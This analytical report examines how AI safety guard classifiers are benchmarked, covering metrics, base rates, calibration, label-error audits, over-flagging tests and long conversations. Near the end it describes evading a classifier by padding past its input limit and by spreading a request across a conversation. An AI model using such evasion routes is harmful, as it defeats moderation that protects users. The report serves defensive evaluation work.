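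AUPRC also includes performance at thresholds that no service would use. Two classifiers can have the same AUPRC even if one catches far more violations at the low false-positive rates that a service can tolerate.

Some classifiers can't be measured this way because they don't provide a fine-grained score. Microsoft's filter returned only a whole number for severity, so Inan and colleagues tried six cutoffs on each dataset and kept the best one. Choosing the cutoff using the test data probably made the filter look slightly better than it would on new messages.

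### When the test uses different categories

A classifier often has to be scored on a dataset with a different taxonomy. Markov and colleagues matched the categories of the two taxonomies where they could. Inan and colleagues object that some categories have no counterpart, such as self-harm in Perspective, and that two policies can draw the line in different places even when their categories have the same name. They use three other methods:

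- **Maximum over categories:** take the classifier's highest score in any of its own categories and check only whether the text is unsafe.
- **One category against all:** test one category at a time, such as hate. Only hateful texts count as violations, and everything else counts as acceptable for this test, including threats and drug recipes.
- **One category against benign items:** test one category at a time, but leave out texts that violate only other categories.

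The last method inflates the classifier's score because it removes the texts most easily confused with the category being tested. Suppose a test has 50 hateful messages, 50 violent ones and 900 acceptable ones. A hate classifier flags 45 of the hateful messages, 30 of the violent ones and 9 of the acceptable ones.

| Method | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
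| Hate against all | 45 | 39 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Hate against benign items | 45 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The classifier confuses violence with hate, but the second row hides this because the violent messages are no longer in the test.

Inan and colleagues used the stricter method for Llama Guard, which they could instruct to check one category at a time. They used the more lenient method for OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective, whose fixed outputs didn't match Llama Guard's categories. Llama Guard still had the highest AUPRC in all six categories, so the scoring method doesn't explain its lead. For criminal planning, it scored 0.927 and OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.596. Llama Guard did benefit from being tested on its own data and policy.

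### A comparison from July 2026

Most recent comparisons use only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares open guard models on seven sets of prompts, and its developers' own models have the highest averages. The table gives F1 scores for the main models.

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI's set | WildGuardTest | Aegis 2.0 | Aegis | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
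| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 51.3 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 67.8 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 72.9 | 80.5 | 54.3 | 71.6 | 69.0 | 57.3 | 84.4 | 70.0 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 75.6 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 75.2 | 98.5 | 82.9 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 88.9 | 80.7 | 89.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 69.5 | 68.3 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68.9 | 68.8 | 88.9 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
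| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| HaloGuard, 0.8B | 83.5 | 83.7 | 95.9 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard, 4B | 84.5 | 87.4 | 96.2 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 92.1 |

Most of the models score 98 or higher on SimpleSafetyTests, but all the prompts in this set are harmful, so a classifier that flagged every message would score 100. The same is true of HarmBench, so two of the seven columns can't reveal false alarms. Without those two columns, Llama Guard 4's average falls from 75.9 to 67.2, and the larger HaloGuard's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen grows from 5 points to 7.

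About three quarters of HaloGuard's original lead over PolyGuard-Qwen comes from OpenAI's evaluation set and ToxicChat. On the first Aegis dataset, HaloGuard scores lower than four of the models in the table. The developers report conflicting false-positive rates for the larger HaloGuard, 3.5 percent in one place and 4.7 percent in another.

The nine measurements in the table aren't all new either. Zaratiana and colleagues published averages over five of these datasets two months earlier. For Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma, NemoGuard, WildGuard and PolyGuard-Qwen, those averages match the ones calculated from HaloGuard's table to one decimal place. One team probably copied the other's figures, or both copied an earlier source, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

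### Familiar and unfamiliar training data

A newer comparison, from October 2026, shows how much scores depend on the training data. Islam and colleagues trained three versions of LR-GUARD, their model with compressed reasoning, each on a different dataset. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs. All three versions used the same base model and method, so differences within a column come from the training data.

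| Training data | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the dataset it was trained on. Training on ToxicChat instead of WildGuardMix raised the ToxicChat score by 14 points, about the same as the larger HaloGuard's lead over WildGuard on that dataset. HaloGuard's developers used ToxicChat's training prompts as style examples, and *HaloGuard 1.0* says that benchmark material also entered the training data as harmless look-alikes. Exposure to ToxicChat material during training could therefore explain much of HaloGuard's lead.

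Training on data from a benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on it, however. GuardReasoner-8B's training data included ToxicChat, yet its F1 there is only 74.8. The best results on ToxicChat have also risen slowly. The T5 classifier that LMSYS released in early 2024 had an F1 of 82.2, only two points below the larger HaloGuard.

Islam and colleagues also copied some results from earlier work that used different set-ups. They list OpenAI's endpoint at 61.4 on ToxicChat, 37.8 on Aegis 2.0 and 12.1 on WildGuardMix. The first figure matches LMSYS's result after lowering the endpoint's threshold to 0.02. If the other two come from the endpoint's ordinary yes-or-no flags, the comparison exaggerates how much better the endpoint does on ToxicChat.

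An out-of-domain test can also resemble the training data. The version of LR-GUARD trained on WildGuardMix had an F1 of 97.9 on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts that Islam and colleagues treat as out of domain. But many of the same researchers built both datasets, so the two may share methods and ideas about what a jailbreak looks like.

### Why the same dataset gives different scores

Suleymanov and colleagues tested classifiers on 270 items from ToxicChat. In this table, the first column of F1 scores comes from tests on ToxicChat's user messages. OpenAI ran the test for gpt-oss-safeguard, and the other scores in that column come from HaloGuard's comparison.

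| Model | User's message | CourtGuard's 270-item sample |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9 | 32 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 72.9 | 31 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 53 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.3 | 49 |

Llama Guard 4 ranks last of the four models in the first column and second in the other, so a company choosing among them could reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of results.

The main known difference is what the models had to judge. ToxicChat's gold labels apply to the user's message, but Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard to judge replies and tested the other models similarly. They gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy instructing it to judge the reply and use the user's message only as context. They counted WildGuard's verdict as "unsafe" only if it found the reply harmful, or if it found the user's message harmful and the chatbot complied.

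Suppose a user asks for racist jokes and the chatbot refuses. WildGuard may correctly label the message harmful, but under this rule the final verdict is "safe". ToxicChat labels the message toxic, so this verdict counts as a miss.

This rule lowers recall but can't explain WildGuard's many false positives. Its recall of 0.59, accuracy of 0.66 and F1 of 0.53 imply that it flagged about 30 percent of the acceptable items. On the full ToxicChat dataset, where about 7 percent of messages are toxic, an F1 of 0.708 is possible only if the false-positive rate is below about 6 percent. The sample's "acceptable" items must therefore be much harder to classify than those in the full dataset, or be labeled differently.

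The same figures imply that about 90 of the 270 items counted as unsafe. Yet Suleymanov and colleagues describe the sample as 180 instances of toxicity and 90 of jailbreaking. They may have counted only the jailbreak prompts as unsafe, in which case WildGuard's correct flags on other toxic messages would count as false alarms. The paper doesn't make this clear, so the 0.53 is weak evidence about how well WildGuard recognizes toxic messages.

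The sample is also small, with about 90 unsafe items, so WildGuard's recall could be off by around 10 percentage points by chance. CourtGuard's lead over WildGuard in this test, 0.58 to 0.53, could easily disappear in another sample.

### GuardZoo

Relabeling several datasets under one set of rules can reduce such differences. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* for 32,460 items from nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. The resulting dataset, GuardZoo, has 15 categories of violation, and some items record the actions of AI agents rather than ordinary chats.

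Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, first labeled every item. The team accepted a label if all three models agreed on both the safety verdict and the categories. The models agreed on 20,133 items, and human adjudicators decided the other 12,327, or 38 percent. The models may have disagreed about safety on far fewer items, because a difference in one category was enough to send an item to a person. More than a third of the unsafe items have several categories, which makes full agreement harder.

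Three models alone assigned 62 percent of GuardZoo's labels, although Mo and colleagues describe it as human-annotated. Nobody checked those labels for mistakes that all three models shared.

To test classifiers on unfamiliar data, the team kept ToxicChat and OpenAI's evaluation set out of training. They fine-tuned guard models on 80 percent of the items from the other seven sources and tested them on the remaining 20 percent and on the two held-out sources. RouteGuard, their own system, identifies which kinds of danger might be present and then sends the conversation to specialized classifiers.

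| Fine-tuned model | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 89.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 88.2 | 84.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5 | 66.3 | 89.2 | 87.1 |

The five models' F1 scores are within about one point of each other on familiar sources but differ by almost 30 points on held-out sources. A company that tested the models only on familiar data would not find out that the Qwen3Guard models do much worse than the others on held-out sources.

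Qwen3Guard-4B's F1 fell by 45 points but its accuracy fell by only 6, partly because the class balance, or proportion of safe and unsafe items, differed between the tests. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that about 60 percent of the familiar test items are unsafe, compared with 15 to 24 percent of the held-out ones. If 20 percent are unsafe, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 80 percent accurate, so 83.1 percent is a poor result.

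The change in class balance alone accounts for about half of Qwen3Guard-4B's drop in F1 and nearly all of its drop in accuracy. Its scores on the familiar items, 60 percent of which were unsafe, imply a recall of about 96 percent and a false-positive rate of about 21 percent. If those rates had held when only 20 percent of items were unsafe, F1 would have fallen to about 69 and accuracy to about 83.

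The rest of the drop in F1 comes from missed violations. Under the same assumption about the held-out sources, the model's recall fell to about 37 percent and its false-positive rate to about 5 percent, so it flagged both violating and harmless content much less often. A lower threshold might recover some of the missed violations, but we can't tell how many from scores at one threshold.

Fine-tuning on the seven familiar sources may have made the model worse on the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's evaluation set. In HaloGuard's comparison, Qwen3Guard-4B without this fine-tuning had F1 scores of 69.5 on ToxicChat and 68.3 on OpenAI's set. The comparison is rough because those tests used the original labels.

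Qwen3Guard-4B was also worse at naming the type of violation in unsafe items from held-out sources. Mo and colleagues measured an F1, pooled over all categories, of 71.3 on familiar sources and 34.6 on held-out ones.

### When violations are rare

A classifier with fixed error rates has lower precision when violations are rarer. If b is the base rate, the share of messages that are violations, then:

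precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports a recall of 90.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 4.3 percent for its smaller model. The table applies these rates to 100,000 messages at four base rates. The two lowest base rates come from Markov and colleagues' 2022 account of OpenAI's traffic, in which 3.4 percent of randomly selected messages broke some rule and 0.04 percent of user prompts involved self-harm.

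| Base rate | Violations | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,250 | 2,150 | 95% | 93 |
| 7.1% (ToxicChat) | 7,100 | 6,426 | 3,995 | 62% | 73 |
| 3.4% (any violation at OpenAI) | 3,400 | 3,077 | 4,154 | 43% | 58 |
| 0.04% (self-harm at OpenAI) | 40 | 36 | 4,298 | 0.8% | 2 |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row, yet F1 falls from 93 to 2. At the lowest base rate, it raises almost 120 false alarms for every violation it catches. For half of its flags to be correct there, it could wrongly flag only about one in 2,800 acceptable messages, a false-positive rate of about 0.04 percent.

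The last row is an extreme case because the 4.3 percent covers false alarms in all categories. A classifier built to detect only self-harm would probably produce fewer. Live traffic also contains many ordinary requests, such as for recipes or computer code, which are easier to recognize as harmless than the borderline prompts in many benchmarks. The false-positive rate in practice could therefore be lower, but even a rate of 1 percent would leave precision below 4 percent at that base rate.

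HaloGuard's average precision of 91.8 percent is about what these error rates would give if 35 percent of messages were violations. A company can't expect that precision on its own traffic if only a few percent of messages break its rules.

A second check can reduce false alarms. HaloGuard's developers suggest running the small model on every message and the larger one on uncertain cases. Suppose a service instead used two classifiers, each with the small model's error rates, and blocked only messages that both flagged. If their mistakes were independent, precision at a base rate of 3.4 percent would rise from 43 to 94 percent, while recall would fall from 90.5 to 82 percent. The two HaloGuard models learned from the same data, so they probably share many mistakes, and the gain in precision would be smaller.

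### Tests for over-flagging

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on which acceptable messages are in the test. XSTest, published in 2024, mixes harmless messages that sound dangerous with harmful ones. Islam and colleagues quote the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", in which "bomb" means to fail.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested several classifiers on 180 XSTest items that included replies. They report accuracy, recall and F1 for this test, but not false-positive rates. The recall figures fit a sample of 28 unsafe and 152 acceptable items, so the false-positive rates can be calculated.

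| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe items caught, of 28 | Acceptable items flagged, of 152 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 98% | 26 | About 2 | 1% |
| WildGuard | 97% | 28 | About 6 | 4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94% | 26 | About 9 | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82% | 25 | About 29 | 19% |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 74% | 25 | About 44 | 29% |
| xGuard | 67% | 27 | About 58 | 38% |

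All six models caught at least 25 of the 28 unsafe items, so they would have scored almost equally well on a test with only unsafe examples, and xGuard would have ranked second. But xGuard also flagged more than a third of the harmless exchanges.

The very low rate for gpt-oss-safeguard calls for the same caution as its low score on ToxicChat. The model ran under a policy of judging the reply and assuming good intent in ambiguous cases, which should reduce false alarms on XSTest. A stricter policy could produce a different result.

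*HaloGuard 1.0* describes XSTest as a test of over-refusal but does not include it among its seven English benchmarks. The paper's 4.3 percent false-positive rate comes from a different mixture of acceptable prompts, so it can't be compared with the rates in the table.

XSTest's results help show whether a classifier takes the context of words into account. They don't predict how many false alarms a service will have in a day, because few real messages are as misleading as its examples. To estimate that number, a company needs a random sample of its own traffic.

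### Are the scores calibrated?

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match how often messages are actually violations, so that roughly 80 percent of messages scoring about 0.8 are violations. A service that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers needs to know whether a score of 0.8 means a probable violation or something much less certain.

AUPRC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example with eight messages would change a 0.8 to a 0.4 but leave the AUPRC the same. F1 at a fixed threshold doesn't measure it either, because with a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "unsafe".

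Guard models often seem too confident. Zaratiana and colleagues noticed overconfident predictions in early versions of GLiGuard and added a term to the training loss to discourage them. The F1 scores they report don't show whether this worked. When Chegini and colleagues tested models that reason before giving a verdict, even wrong verdicts often had scores close to 0 or 1.

A classifier that is well calibrated on one dataset can also be poorly calibrated on another with a different base rate. Suppose half the messages in a test are violations, and 80 percent of those the classifier scores at 0.8 are violations. ToxicChat has about 13 acceptable messages for every violation. If the classifier scores each kind of message as before, only about 23 percent of the messages it scores at 0.8 there will be violations. At a base rate of 3.4 percent, the figure is 12 percent. Jigsaw normalized Perspective's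 scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so a developer who read them as probabilities in ordinary traffic would have overestimated how likely messages were to be toxic.

HaloGuard's developers call their thresholds calibrated, meaning that they chose each one to balance misses against false alarms. This doesn't require a score of 0.8 to mean an 80 percent chance of a violation, so a threshold can work well on similar data even if the scores are overconfident.

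To interpret the scores as probabilities, a company can label a sample of its own messages from each range of scores and count the violations.

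## How much do wrong or contested labels change the scores?

The scores in these comparisons are based on the assumption that the gold labels are correct. In 2026, the HaloGuard and CourtGuard teams checked the labels by rereading test items where their own classifier disagreed with them. The HaloGuard team concluded that about half of its classifier's apparent failures were label errors. The CourtGuard team changed about one label in seven in its samples of BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Errors on that scale can change which classifier looks best, but both teams chose the labels to review in a way that favored their own system.

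### The arithmetic of label errors

Suppose a test has 1,000 messages, of which 100 are labeled toxic, but 15 of those 100 are actually acceptable. A perfect classifier flags only the other 85. Measured against these labels, its precision is 100 percent, but its recall is 85 percent and its F1 is 92, while a classifier that repeats all of the annotators' mistakes gets an F1 of 100.

When some gold labels are wrong, a classifier that makes mistakes can score higher than a perfect one. Suppose 100 messages are labeled as violations, but 15 of them are mislabeled. Scored against the gold labels, a perfect classifier finds the 85 real violations and appears to miss 15, for an F1 of 92. Another classifier flags the 15 mislabeled messages and misses 10 of the real violations. It gets 90 true positives and 10 misses, for an F1 of 95. With correct labels, its F1 would be 86.

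Now suppose that all 100 toxic labels are right, but 15 of the 900 messages labeled acceptable are violations. A perfect classifier flags 115 messages, and 15 of them count as false alarms, so its precision is 87 percent and its F1 is 93. Those 15 errors affect only 1.7 percent of the acceptable labels, but they lower F1 almost as much as getting 15 percent of the toxic labels wrong.

Both effects fit in one formula. Let V be the number of violations with correct labels, A the number of acceptable messages labeled as violations, and H the number of violations labeled acceptable. Then:

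F1 of a perfect classifier = 2V / (2V + A + H)

With 85 correctly labeled violations and 15 errors of each kind, the result is 170 / 200, or 85.

The larger HaloGuard has an F1 of 84.5 on ToxicChat, where about 7 percent of messages are labeled toxic. If 15 percent of the toxic labels and 1.2 percent of the acceptable ones were wrong, a perfect classifier would also score about 85. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show that a few wrong labels could hide the difference between a good classifier and a perfect one.

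Scores on WildGuardTest may already be near the limit set by label errors. Agreement among its annotators suggests that a majority vote of three is right about 95 percent of the time, so a perfect classifier would get an F1 of about 95 on a balanced test. The two HaloGuard models score 95.9 and 96.2. The labels are probably somewhat better than this estimate, because the team cleaned them after the vote. Even so, an extra point at this level could come from a classifier learning the annotators' habits.

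### HaloGuard's audit

HaloGuard's developers collected 1,420 failures from two rounds of testing on English benchmarks. Reviewers compared each one with HaloGuard's own written policy and judged 731 (51.5 percent) to be label errors, 648 (45.6 percent) to be real mistakes by HaloGuard, and 41 (2.9 percent) to be ambiguous.

Nearly all the label errors were among the apparent misses, which are prompts that the benchmark labeled harmful and HaloGuard let through. Reviewers sided with HaloGuard on 77 percent of these but on only 3 percent of its apparent false alarms, so *HaloGuard 1.0* accepts almost all the false alarms as genuine errors. Together with the totals, these percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

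Two of the prompts labeled harmful were "Tell me a joke about men", which the reviewers considered harmless humor, and "Write a plan for world domination", which they considered an obvious exaggeration. They judged HaloGuard correct in only a few of the cases counted as false alarms, such as when it flagged instructions for an attack presented as fiction.

The developers then recalculated the scores with the corrected labels. The miss rate in the table is the share of violations the classifier fails to flag.

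| Model | Labels | F1 | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard, 0.8B | Original | 90.9 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| HaloGuard, 0.8B | Corrected | 95.3 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| HaloGuard, 4B | Original | 92.1 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| HaloGuard, 4B | Corrected | 95.9 | 2.6% | 3.4% |

The correction adds 4.4 points to the smaller model's F1, more than its original lead over the best competing model. But the corrected figures don't quite follow from the review. In the round for which the developers report coverage, reviewers examined 74 percent of the misses. If 77 percent of those were label errors, the correction would remove 57 percent of all misses, and the miss rate would fall to about 4.3 percent, not the reported 3.1 percent.

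The drop in the false-positive rate is harder to explain. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, it comes mainly from the relabeled misses, which increase the number of acceptable prompts. But HaloGuard's precision suggests that roughly 35 percent of the test prompts are violations. With that share, relabeling every miss would lower the false-positive rate only from 4.3 to 4.1 percent. Averaging across benchmarks with different shares of violations might account for the rest of the drop. Pooling all the prompts gives a corrected F1 of about 94, so most of the improvement in F1 remains.

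The paper gives two false-positive rates for the larger model, 3.5 and 4.7 percent, and its miss rates for that model also conflict. The figures outside the audit's table, which include a miss rate of 7.7 percent, show the larger model catching more violations than the smaller one but raising slightly more false alarms, whereas the table shows it catching fewer violations and raising fewer false alarms.

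### Reviewing only one classifier's failures

The corrected scores could still be too high, because when HaloGuard and the annotators make the same mistake, it counts as a correct verdict and the audit never examines it. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the scores "a conservative lower bound" because failures that nobody reviewed still count against the model, but this assumes that every label HaloGuard agreed with is right.

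If 5 percent of the violations HaloGuard appeared to catch were really acceptable prompts, correcting those labels too would lower the pooled F1 from about 94 back to its original 91.

This kind of audit can also make two equally good classifiers score differently. In a hypothetical test, 20 of the 100 messages labeled toxic are acceptable. Classifiers A and B each catch 72 of the 80 real violations and flag 10 of the 20 mislabeled messages, but not the same 10. Neither flags any other acceptable messages.

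| Labels | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 |
| Corrected after a review of A's failures | 95 | 84 |
| Fully corrected | 89 | 89 |

The review corrects the 10 wrong labels that A disagreed with but leaves the 10 that A agreed with. B's answers on the first group now count as false alarms, and its answers on the second group still count as misses.

HaloGuard's developers published corrected scores only for their own models. The corrected 95.3 can't be compared with the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, the best competing model, because they scored PolyGuard-Qwen with the original labels. It may also have marked many of the same jokes and exaggerations as safe.

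### CourtGuard's audit

Suleymanov and colleagues rescored the competing classifiers. They looked for disagreements between CourtGuard and the gold labels in 1,785 items sampled from eight datasets, and changed a label only if all three reviewers agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

They changed the labels on 22 of the 150 items in their BeaverTails sample (14.67 percent) and 39 of the 270 in their ToxicChat sample (14.44 percent). The main text gives the size of the BeaverTails sample as 180, but only the appendix's figure of 150 fits the percentage.

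The description of the method covers only content that CourtGuard flagged despite a "safe" label, but the scores before and after the audit imply that most label changes in ToxicChat and BeaverTails were from unsafe to safe. In ToxicChat, about 28 labels changed from unsafe to safe and about 11 from safe to unsafe. In BeaverTails, nearly all of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Across all eight datasets, the number of unsafe labels fell only from 817 to 799, so most changes in the other six must have been from safe to unsafe.

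Some corrections are convincing. One BeaverTails reply describes foxglove, a garden plant, and warns that it can be toxic in large amounts. The original label, "unsafe", is hard to defend under any policy in this field.

Other label changes are doubtful. In an example from HarmBench, a user asks how to find chop shops, garages that take stolen cars apart. In the printed excerpt, the chatbot suggests contacting the Los Angeles police and the motor vehicle department, and asking at junkyards. The audit changed the label from safe to unsafe on the grounds that the reply helps the user find such garages. The original label seems more sensible, since the reply refers the user to the police. Reviewers who have just read an argument for changing a label may all be persuaded by the same bad argument.

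The table gives F1 scores before and after the changes. CourtGuard ran on gpt-oss-20b with two rounds of debate.

| Model | ToxicChat, before | ToxicChat, after | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard | 58 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| WildGuard | 53 | 66 | 88 | 93 |
| xGuard | 50 | 48 | 83 | 84 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 49 | 57 | 64 | 71 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 32 | 50 | 70 | 78 |
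| ShieldGemma, 27B | 31 | 37 | 67 | 73 |

CourtGuard's accuracy rose by 14 points on both datasets, about the same as the share of labels changed. Nearly every change therefore turned one of its errors into a correct verdict, as expected, because the team reviewed only CourtGuard's errors. But WildGuard's accuracy on ToxicChat also rose, by 11 points, so about 34 of the 39 changes helped it too. The reviewers evidently weren't just endorsing judgments that only CourtGuard made.

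CourtGuard's lead over WildGuard on ToxicChat grew from 5 points to 12 after the audit, but its lead in average F1 across the eight datasets stayed at 2. Suleymanov and colleagues' conclusion that the audit widened CourtGuard's lead over classifiers with fixed rules therefore depends on the comparison.

To avoid reviewing only disagreements, the team also had three annotators label all 850 replies in a set of responses to jailbreak prompts and similar requests, using the safety policy of the industry group MLCommons. On this set, CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both had an F1 of 90, and WildGuard had 87. On the audited benchmarks, CourtGuard averaged 90 and gpt-oss-safeguard only 82. gpt-oss-safeguard may have matched CourtGuard on the new set partly because its instructions followed the same MLCommons policy as the annotators, but this was also the only test where the labels did not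 depend on CourtGuard's disagreements.

### Mistakes and differences of policy

The CourtGuard audit based its ToxicChat labels on the chatbot's reply instead of the user's message, so many of its label changes don't show that the original annotators were wrong. Several of the sampled items had no reply, and the audit labeled these safe because an empty reply can't help anyone do harm, even though the user's message could still be toxic.

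This probably explains why xGuard fell from third place to fifth on ToxicChat. xGuard read only the user's message in this comparison, so it did worse once the labels depended more on the reply. Suleymanov and colleagues admit in their appendix that a changed label doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark was wrong, although elsewhere they describe the audit as removing "label noise".

HaloGuard's audit has a similar problem, because HaloGuard's policy excludes plain insults. Its developers left out RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity test, for that reason but kept ToxicChat. If ToxicChat labels an insult to the chatbot as toxic, HaloGuard's reviewers would have to call that a label error. The paper doesn't report how many of the 731 label errors are of this kind.

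Even the label on the joke about men depends on the policy, since a company that bans humor about gender could reasonably call the request a violation. Another prompt asks in Spanish how to "stalk" photos on Facebook. The reviewers changed its label because looking at public photos isn't illegal, but many policies also forbid harassment that is legal.

A company that shares HaloGuard's policy should prefer the corrected scores, while one that wants to block insults should give more weight to the original ones.

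### Labels that people dispute

HaloGuard's reviewers found only 2.9 percent of the failures ambiguous, which is surprisingly few because hard cases should be more common among failures. In *DisaBench*, two annotators disagreed on 27 percent of ordinary test replies. HaloGuard's detailed policy may have settled many cases, but there would also be few ambiguous verdicts if only one person reviewed each prompt. The paper doesn't report how many people reviewed each prompt or how often they agreed.

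In the CourtGuard audit, a disputed item kept its original label. This prevents hasty changes but leaves labels in the corrected set that one or two of the three reviewers considered wrong.

The treatment of disputed items can change scores more than HaloGuard's whole audit did. In the first Aegis test set, annotators marked 639 samples as unsafe and another 148 as needing caution. A classifier that flags exactly those 639 has an F1 of 100 if the 148 count as acceptable, but a recall of 81 percent and an F1 of 90 if they count as violations.

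### Wrong labels in training data

Developers often use a classifier's failures to choose new training examples, so errors in test labels can also affect training. If HaloGuard's team had added all of the model's roughly 930 apparent misses to the training data as harmful examples, about three quarters of them would have taught it to block prompts that its policy allows.

The team treats only the confirmed errors as useful for training. This avoids teaching the model from wrong labels, but it can make later test scores less independent of the training. The team excludes the benchmarks' test prompts from the training data, but if they write new examples to fix mistakes found on those prompts, the next version will be better prepared for that test.

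Random label errors do limited harm when there is plenty of data, as Na found with a small encoder. If each label has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of labels on 101 similar training messages will almost certainly be right, but the majority on only three will be wrong about 22 percent of the time. Random errors therefore do more harm in rare categories, such as threatening hate or self-harm.

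Nearly all the benchmark label errors that HaloGuard's audit found were harmless prompts labeled harmful. This suggests that annotators keep making the same mistake, which more data wouldn't correct.

HaloGuard's developers also looked for bad labels in their training data by having a language model explain why each label was correct and flagging any it couldn't justify. This can catch obvious mistakes, but language models are good at finding plausible reasons, so a wrong label near the policy's boundary could easily pass.

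### A fairer audit

A fair audit would start with a random sample that includes labels the classifiers agreed with. Because violations are rare, the auditors should sample toxic and acceptable labels separately. A random 1,000 messages from ToxicChat would include only about 71 labeled toxic. If 15 percent of those labels were wrong, the estimate of that error rate could be off by about 8 percentage points in either direction. With 300 toxic labels, the margin would be about 4 points.

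The other 700 messages in the sample could then come from those labeled acceptable. If 1 percent of these labels were wrong, the auditors would find about seven missed violations. Based on that result, the full dataset could contain about 40 to 190 of them, compared with roughly 720 messages labeled toxic. To narrow that range, the auditors could review extra messages flagged by at least one of several classifiers, and weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. Choosing classifiers from different developers would keep the audit from favoring any one of them.

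The reviewers should see only what the original annotators saw. For ToxicChat, that means the user's message without the existing label or any classifier's verdict or reasoning. At least three reviewers should judge each item independently, and the auditors should publish how often the reviewers agreed. The auditors should keep items that remain disputed in a separate group, so that researchers can report scores twice, once with those items counted as violations and once with them counted as acceptable.

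The reviewers should apply the dataset's original policy first. If a company also wants to know how well a classifier fits the company's own rules, the reviewers can judge the same items again under those rules. They should count a label as a mistake if it conflicts with the original policy, but not if it conflicts only with the company's rules. Some cases will have no clear answer because ToxicChat's definition of toxicity is open-ended.

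For GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues relabeled every item from nine datasets, so they didn't favor items whose labels one classifier disagreed with. But they used a new taxonomy for all nine, so a label could have changed either because the original was wrong or because the rules were different.

Finally, the auditors should rescore every classifier with the corrected labels and publish those labels with a version number. ToxicChat already has more than one version, so two papers that report scores on "ToxicChat" may have used different versions of the test.

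## Do the classifiers work on long conversations, other languages and live traffic?

Most benchmark items are a single message or exchange, in English, on a general subject. People also talk to chatbots for hours, in dozens of languages, and about specialized work such as securities trading or jury selection. Classifiers often score lower on these conversations, sometimes much lower. Live traffic usually has no gold labels, so researchers can count how often a classifier flags something but can't measure how often it is wrong.

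### Harm that no single message contains

Suppose a user sends a chatbot these invented messages over the course of an evening:

- "What kinds of security tags do clothes shops use?"
- "Which of those open with a magnet?"
- "How strong does the magnet have to be?"
- "What time of day are department stores busiest?"

A new shop assistant could ask any one of these questions, so a classifier that reads one message at a time has no reason to flag them, but together they look like preparation for theft. A chatbot's replies can also become harmful as they accumulate. A companion chatbot that tells a user once that it misses them probably does little harm, but repeating the claim every night may make it harder for a lonely person to leave.

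A long conversation may also exceed the classifier's input limit. If a service cuts off longer inputs, a user can put enough harmless filler before a harmful request that the classifier never sees the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends a sliding window instead. The service divides the conversation into overlapping pieces, classifies each one, and flags the whole conversation if any piece is classified as unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that start every 2,048 tokens, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes four passes. HaloGuard's training examples had at most 1,200 tokens, so windows of 1,024 tokens would be closer to their length. If those windows started every 512 tokens, the same conversation would take 19 passes.

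*HaloGuard 1.0* gives no accuracy results for this method. Checking more windows creates more chances of a false alarm. If each window of a harmless conversation had a 4.3 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of flagging the conversation would be 16 percent with four windows and 57 percent with 19. Overlapping windows share text, so the real figures would be lower, but long harmless conversations would still be wrongly flagged more often than short ones.

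The developers also expect sliding windows to catch requests spread across a conversation. This works only if a single window contains enough of the request to look harmful. If the four questions about security tags are far enough apart, each window will contain one harmless question.

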